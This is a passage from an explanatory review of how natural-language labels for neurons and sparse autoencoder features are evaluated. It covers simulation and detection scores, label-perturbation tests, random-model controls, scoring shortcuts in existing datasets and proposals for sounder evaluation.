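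The output test is somewhat circular because VocabProj lists the words that a feature promotes, and a model with that feature turned up will tend to write those words. The test also holds the feature at a chosen value, which shows what the feature can do to the output but not how much the model relies on it in ordinary text. Even with these advantages, scores for features inside the layers reached only about 45% to 50%, compared with about 66% for features of the residual stream. Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that Paulo and colleagues also found the two kinds of test to disagree, with a negative correlation between several input-based scores and a score based on interventions.

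### How the two kinds of label differ

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 features of Gemma 2 2B:

| Relation between the labels | Share of features |
|---|---|
| They are similar | 41% |
| They describe different aspects that fit together | 23% |
| The output label is a more general version of the input label | 23% |
| They have no clear relation | 13% |

In one case where the labels fit together, the input label was "References to political events and milestones" and the output label was about units of time, such as days and weeks. The feature may help the model generate text about when a political event happened. The sample included only labels that passed both tests, so agreement among ordinary labels is probably lower.

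Output labels can also help find inputs that activate *dead* features, which never fired on the original dataset. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote prompts from the output labels and the promoted or suppressed tokens, and activated 62% of the dead residual-stream features they tried, but only 9.1% of those inside the layers. The test was lenient, because a feature counted as activated if just one of about 1,600 prompts succeeded. Still, the results show that the original dataset lacked inputs that activate many of these features.

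### Reading a feature's role from the weights

A list of promoted words poorly describes a feature that doesn't promote any particular words. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) therefore use the model's weights, without a probing dataset, to look at more than the vocabulary. They compare the feature's encoder weights with the input tokens to see which tokens should activate it, and its decoder direction with the output tokens to see which it promotes. They also calculate how the feature affects attention in the next layer, the step that determines which earlier tokens each token takes information from.

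Liu and Deng counted a feature as *semantic* if its top tokens were similar in spelling and meaning and its effect was concentrated on few tokens. One such feature promotes "freezer", "ice" and "chilled". On the output side, 24% of features in the smaller Gemma 2 model and 26% in the larger met both criteria. These exact shares depend on cut-offs set at the median of one chosen layer. The pattern across layers is more robust, with a high share of semantic features in early and late layers and a lower share in the middle.

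In Llama 3.1 8B, the share of features with coherent output tokens starts near zero and rises to over 50% in the last layer. The share with coherent input tokens is high in the early layers and negligible after the first third of the model. VocabProj would therefore reveal little about Llama's early features, which mostly detect input tokens.

Liu and Deng checked these predictions by setting features to zero on the prompts that activated them most. For comparison, they removed features of similar size that were active at the same position but had no coherent tokens. In 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model, removing the semantic feature changed the score of its top token more than removing the comparison feature did. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 for semantic features, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the others. Even a change of 0.8 multiplies a token's odds by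 about 2.2. The effects are probably smaller in ordinary text, because these prompts were the ones where the features were strongest.

The attention results are further from what a normal label contains. Some features, in at least one part of the attention layer, make a token take nearly all its information from positions where a few particular other features are active. Removing such a feature changed the attention pattern 43 to 2,161 times as much, at the median, as removing a comparable one. This is good evidence that the feature has a role, but describing that role in words would first require reliable labels for the other features involved.

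## Do high scores show that explanations are right?

Researchers usually judge a label by a score, whether it describes a unit's inputs or its effects, because nobody can check hundreds of thousands of labels by hand. Scores are useful for this only if wrong labels score low. In the audit of GPT-2 XL, the explanations all had simulation scores of at least 0.8, yet the neurons failed to fire on about a third of the cases the explanations covered.

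### An error that five random excerpts miss

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* uses an invented neuron to show how a wrong explanation can score highly. The neuron fires only on "2000", but its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". If the two years are equally common, the explanation has a precision of 0.5. The simulation score uses five top-activating excerpts and five random ones. The top five all contain "2000", so a simulator that follows the explanation gets them right, and it makes a mistake only if a random excerpt contains "2001".

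If a share p of all excerpts contain "2001", the probability that at least one of the five does is

1 − (1 − p)⁵

For p = 0.1%, this is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. In the other 99.5% of tests, the wrong explanation can get a perfect score. The test would need about 3,000 random excerpts to have a 95% chance of including a "2001".

Even an excerpt with "2001" would lower the score only slightly. Suppose the ten excerpts contain "2000" five times and "2001" once, and the simulator predicts the same activation for all six. The correlation is then about 5/√(5 × 6), or 0.91, above the 0.8 threshold that OpenAI used to select its best explanations.

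Among the 300 audited neurons, the correlation between the simulation score and F1 was −0.1, so sorting these explanations by score would not have put the more accurate ones at the top. But all 300 neurons scored between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range weakens any correlation, so an explanation that scores 0.9 may still be much better than one that scores 0.1.

### Two lists of numbers

The example of the years is about one score, but the field uses many. Oikarinen and colleagues found that 19 published ways of evaluating a label share a common form. Each compares two lists with one entry per input. The first list, a, contains the unit's activations. The second, c, records how well each input fits the label, usually as 1 or 0. The evaluation is some function s(a, c).

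The methods differ in four choices:

- the function that compares the lists, such as IoU or correlation
- who or what fills in c
- whether an entry stands for a whole input, a pixel or a token
- the probing dataset, which should not be the one used to write the label

When people rate top-activating images, c is the share of raters who think the label fits, and the function is recall. In network dissection, c comes from human annotations of pixels, and the function is IoU. In simulation, c consists of GPT-4's predictions, and the function is correlation. In *CoSy*, c is 1 for pictures generated from the label and 0 for the control photographs.

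This form makes it possible to keep the other three choices fixed and test the function alone.

### Halving and doubling the label

Oikarinen and colleagues start from a label that fits a unit well and damage it in two ways. In the *missing labels test*, they change a random half of the 1s in c to 0, which makes the label too narrow. In the *extra labels test*, they change enough random 0s to 1 to double the number of 1s, which makes the label too broad. Either change should lower the score.

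We can work out the results by hand for a label that fits perfectly. Halving or doubling the label lowers IoU from 1 to 0.5. Recall falls to 0.5 when the label is halved but stays at 1 when it is doubled, as it did for the overly broad label "animal" on the unit that fires on pets. Precision stays at 1 when the label is halved and falls to 0.5 when it is doubled. If the unit fires rarely, correlation falls to about 0.71 in both tests.

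The researchers counted how often the score fell by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1. They did this for real units in eight settings, covering image and language models, and for simulated units that match their label perfectly. A measure passed if its score fell in more than 90% of cases in every test. The table shows the results for real units.

| Measure | Where it has served | Score fell when the label was halved | Score fell when the label was doubled |
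|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Ratings of top-activating examples | 99% | 0% |
| IoU | Network dissection, logical formulas | 94% | 100% |
| Weighted mutual information | CLIP-Dissect, with small differences | 96% | 59% |
| AUC, as used in *CoSy* | *CoSy* | 53% | 100% |
| Difference in average activation | *CoSy*; SASC and MAIA, with small differences | 60% | 99% |
| Correlation, top-and-random sampling | GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 | 88% | 60% |
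| Rank correlation, top-and-random sampling | *Towards Monosemanticity* | 80% | 60% |
| F1 | The audit of GPT-2 XL | 94% | 100% |
| Correlation, ordinary sampling | Later work on image networks | 99% | 100% |

Of the 18 measures, five passed: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, F1 and the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision and recall over all thresholds. Two were borderline, including weighted mutual information.

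Correlation passes with ordinary sampling and fails with top-and-random sampling, so the choice of examples causes the failure. The researchers drew 25 inputs from the top 0.2% and 25 at random. If a unit fires on 0.2% of inputs, a doubled label such as "the years 2000 and 2001" wrongly covers another 0.2%. The chance that 25 random inputs include any of those is about 5%.

Rarity explains most of the other failures too. For simulated units that fire on more than 10% of inputs, every measure except recall passed the extra labels test, but the features of sparse autoencoders fire far less often than that. Detection, which uses equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages, amounts to balanced accuracy, which also failed the extra labels test. If a feature fires on one passage in 1,000 and its label covers twice as many, a perfect judge rejects 99.9% of the non-activating passages.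 The detection score is therefore 0.9995, even though half of the passages that fit the label don't activate the feature.

Tests on generated images have the opposite bias. Some control photographs may also show the concept, but they count as 0 because nobody has checked them, so c is always missing some 1s. Oikarinen and colleagues conclude that such tests can only use measures that fail the missing labels test.

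They call passing both tests necessary but not sufficient. They also checked whether each measure scored correct labels higher than wrong ones, using units whose correct label is known, such as the output units of a classifier. On a scale where guessing gives about 0 and a perfect ranking gives 1, ordinary correlation reached 0.88 and correlation with top-and-random sampling only 0.66. But IoU, which passed both tests, scored barely higher than precision, which failed one (0.81 against 0.80). Most of the competing labels were plainly wrong, and even a biased measure can reject those. The bias matters more when the labels are similar, such as "2000" and "2000 and 2001".

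### Features of networks that have learned nothing

A label can pass all these tests and still reveal little about what a network has learned. To find out how much of a score depends on learning, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. They used the Pythia models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, in several versions:

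- the normal trained model
- the model as it was before any training
- the model with new random weights that have the same average and spread as the trained ones, either with or without the original embeddings (the table that converts each token into numbers)
- a noise control, in which the trained model receives fresh random numbers each time a token occurs, so that no token has a consistent representation

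Llama 3.1 70B wrote labels for 100 features from each autoencoder and scored them by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. The average fuzzing score therefore did not distinguish a trained model from an untrained one.

The features themselves help explain why. One feature of the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model fires on the word "trainers", whether the passage is about tennis coaches, training equipment or running shoes. Another fires on "papers". A model with random weights still processes the same word in a similar way each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature for it. We can see this in the simplest case. Suppose a token's activations are x = Dz, where z lists a few active sources and D contains their directions. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

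Wx = (WD)z

The same few sources are active, and only their directions have changed. Real networks also have non-linear steps. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues found that random networks may even make their inputs sparser, but they did not determine which effect explains the main result.

They did find a difference that the average score did not show. For each feature, they measured how widely its activation was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread grew with depth, while in random models most features responded to only one or a few tokens at every depth. Only the trained models had features that responded to many different tokens and still had accurate explanations.

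The main result had exceptions. The random versions of the smallest models scored relatively low, and Bricken and colleagues had found a clear difference between trained and random one-layer models. The samples of 100 features were also fairly small. But the scores don't have to be identical to support the main point, which is that a high score is evidence that a label predicts a feature's activations, not that training produced the feature. "Fires on the word 'papers'" can be a correct label for a feature of an untrained model.

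The score also barely changed with the quality of the autoencoder. For Pythia-1B, the researchers trained one with a very small dictionary and only four active features per token. It reconstructed the activations much worse than their standard autoencoder, but the explanations of its features scored about the same.

### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model alone and randomised the autoencoder instead. As Lamsiyah and colleagues point out, the two controls test for different sources of apparent interpretability. Korznikov and colleagues built three restricted versions:

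- In the *frozen decoder*, the features' directions are random and never change.
- In the *soft-frozen decoder*, each direction can move during training, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- In the *frozen encoder*, the weights that determine what activates each feature are random. Training changes only the activation threshold and the decoder.

For Gemma 2 2B, they drew 200 features from each autoencoder. GPT-4o-mini wrote a label for each feature from up to 15 top-activating passages, then used the label to tell 50 activating passages from 50 random ones, as in detection. Average accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained autoencoder and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. The gaps were similarly small on other common tests. Predicting a concept such as sentiment from a single feature gave an accuracy of 0.72 for the trained autoencoder and 0.69 for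 the restricted one, and a test of editing facts through features gave 0.72 and 0.73, respectively.

The soft-frozen result is less damaging than it sounds, because a cosine similarity of 0.8 leaves a lot of freedom. If r is the random starting direction, training can move the feature to

0.8r + 0.6u

where u is any direction at right angles to r. The feature can therefore reach a similarity of 0.6 with almost any direction that training prefers. The activations here are lists of 2,304 numbers, for which two random directions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. The encoder was also free to learn when each feature should fire. So the features in this control were far from random.

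The frozen encoder is a better control for labels of what activates a feature, because it sets what activates each feature at random. With this control, the score did reveal a difference, as only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7. In a dictionary of 73,728 features, the same share would still be about 22,000 features with fairly good labels, even though training had set only the threshold at which they fire. A researcher who showed only the best examples from such a dictionary could make it look quite convincing.

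Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of current evaluations rather than a verdict on sparse autoencoders. They propose that anyone presenting a new design should show that it clearly beats these controls.

### Right answers without the explanation

The controls so far change what is being explained. Chen left that unchanged and asked how well one could do on existing tests without reading the explanation.

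Language models had an average accuracy of 0.838 on Neuronpedia's 1,001 stored fuzzing tests for GPT-2 small. Chen tried a rule on the same tests that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked. Its accuracy was 0.979, even though it ignores both the explanation and the words of the passage.

The rule works because of how Neuronpedia builds the test. In 91.3% of the activating passages, the strongest activation is on the middle token, and the software marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the peak. For the non-activating passages, it chooses positions with a random number generator that it restarts each time, so it repeatedly marks the same positions, which rarely include the middle. It also marks more tokens in the non-activating passages, 3.6 on average compared with 1.9, and a rule that only counts the marks was right 96.9% of the time.

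The figure of 0.979 is uncertain, though, because Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks. Chen reconstructed them from the software's code and had to guess which version had produced them. If the marks in non-activating passages were at random positions instead, the rule would score 0.880 and beat the models in only 523 of the 1,001 tests, which could easily be chance. The counting rule doesn't depend on the positions, so this doubt doesn't affect it.

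The models also showed little sign of using the middle token. On a smaller set of 50 features, three models each judged 16 passages for which the middle-token rule gives the wrong answer. Each model accepted 9 or 10 of the 11 activating passages whose middle token was unmarked, and rejected all five non-activating passages whose middle token was marked. Sixteen passages is a small sample, but a model that had discovered the rule should also have scored higher than 0.838. The evidence about counting is less clear, because the models tended to be more accurate on features for which the counting rule was also accurate.

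The shortcut is a more serious risk for scorers trained on such data. Chen trained a small model on the stored passages to predict which tokens activate a feature, and it scored 0.526 on new features. The same model trained without explanations scored 0.438, so most of the first score could come from the text and the way the passages were built.

OpenAI's data for GPT-2 XL allow a different shortcut. The file for each neuron lists its five top-activating excerpts first. Predicting activity on every token of those five, and none anywhere else, gives an average correlation of 0.227 over 400 neurons, while GPT-4's simulations score 0.160. GPT-4 can't have used this rule, because it didn't see the order of the excerpts, and Chen thought of the rule only after looking at the data. But the comparison shows that someone can get a fairly good simulation score by recognising which excerpts are active,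 without locating the active tokens inside them.

The simulation score splits exactly into these two parts:

r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂

Here r_w is the correlation within excerpts, after subtracting each excerpt's average, and r_b is the correlation between the excerpts' average true activations and their average simulated activations. η² is the share of the variation in the true activations that comes from differences between excerpts, and η̂² is the same share for the simulated activations. If a predictor gives every token its excerpt's true average, the first part is zero and the score is η. In OpenAI's data η averages 0.288, well above GPT-4's score.

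This affects comparisons between simulators. A commercial model called Jev beat GPT-4 on these neurons by 0.037, but 0.027 of that came from differences between excerpts, so its advantage in locating the active tokens was much smaller than the total.

Better-built data largely remove the problem. For 49 features, Chen cut passages of 64 tokens from ordinary web text, with the strongest activation at a random position. The best rule based on position alone then scored 0.015. Jev scored 0.331 with each feature's own explanation and 0.013 when Chen shuffled the explanations among the features, so it clearly used them. An open model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.194 with the matching explanations and 0.019 with the shuffled ones.

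Jev's scores were higher on Neuronpedia's passages for 44 of the 49 features, although those passages were shorter. The features' ranking changed less, with a rank correlation of 0.73 between the two sets of scores. The old scores may therefore be useful for comparing features within one dataset, even if their absolute level means little.

### Settings, shared labels and mixed causes

Even comparing scores is risky when two research groups build their tests differently. According to Chen's summary, *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* finds that the choice of text corpus and the random draw of examples affect scores more than the design of the autoencoder. Both also change which features rank highest. If this is right, a difference of a few hundredths between the scores of autoencoders from different papers is no reason to prefer one.

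Even if everyone uses the same settings, a test that examines one feature at a time can't show whether the same label fits another feature equally well. McCann analysed what he describes as the largest public collection of labels written by human experts for autoencoder features, and found that 82.1% of the features share their label with at least one other.

If Bricken and colleagues' three features for base64 all get the label "base64", each should do well in a detection test, because random passages rarely contain base64. But the label would not help someone who wanted only the feature for strings that encode ordinary text. McCann proposes *discrimination scoring*, which judges a label by how well it distinguishes its feature from others. In this example, the scorer could receive passages that activate one of the three features and passages that activate the other two, and the label "base64"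 would give it no way to tell them apart.

Two features may correctly share a label because they respond to the same thing. The problem is then in the dictionary, and a longer label wouldn't help. Most scores don't distinguish this case from a labelling mistake. Low scores are also ambiguous, since the problem may be with either the feature or the explainer.

DECODE, the system built by Kim and colleagues, is meant to find out which part failed. Three language models write explanations of each feature independently, and three kinds of score evaluate every explanation. A researcher then works through three stages:

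1. Compare pairs of similar features. If they divide one concept along an arbitrary boundary, the autoencoder is at fault.
2. Check whether the explanations match what the activating passages share. If they do, the feature counts as well explained.
3. For each remaining feature, decide whether the explainers missed a pattern in the form of the words, missed a pattern in the context, or had no pattern to find.

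The researcher needs a new explanation if the old one missed a pattern, but a new autoencoder if the split is arbitrary. A researcher can't inspect 16,384 features this way, so DECODE trains a classifier on the researcher's first judgements and applies it to the remaining features. It also suggests which features to inspect next. Three experts tried the system on a dictionary of that size.

DECODE treats agreement among the explainers and scores as a sign that an explanation is reliable. Agreement can reasonably guide what to inspect first, but it is weak evidence that a label is right. Language models that see the same top-activating passages can easily make the same mistake, just as three people who saw only a unit's pictures of cats would all label it "cat", even if it also responded to other things. Kim and colleagues add the scores because they acknowledge that agreement may reflect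 shared biases. But the scores also come from language models, so the human judgements are the most independent part of the system.

### What a sound evaluation would report

Some of these problems concern a whole scoring procedure, and researchers can test for them on a sample of a few hundred features. For the procedure, a sound evaluation would report:

- **The score with shuffled explanations.** If it is nearly as high as the score with the right ones, the scorer isn't using the explanations.
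- **The best score without any explanation.** Chen recommends printing this next to the main score. For fuzzing, one could copy the positions of the marks in each non-activating passage from a randomly chosen activating one. Any rule that reads only the marks would then be right half the time on average. Chen has proved this but hasn't yet built such a test.
- **The part of a simulation score that comes from within excerpts.** This shows whether the simulator finds the right tokens.
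- **The score for a randomised model and a randomised autoencoder.** The gap between these and the real ones is better evidence of learned features than the score alone.
- **The variation across corpora and random draws.** Without it, readers can't tell whether a difference between two methods is larger than the noise.
- **Any overlap between the examples used for writing and testing.** In the current version of delphi, a widely used open-source tool for labelling features, Chen found that 10 of the 50 test passages for each feature had also gone to the explainer.

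Good results on all six would still not show whether any particular label is right. To test that, the evaluation needs to measure the label's precision and recall on new inputs, by searching for both kinds of error as the audit of GPT-2 XL did, and estimate how common those inputs are in ordinary text. It also needs to compare the feature with those whose labels are most similar, using passages that activate one but not the other.
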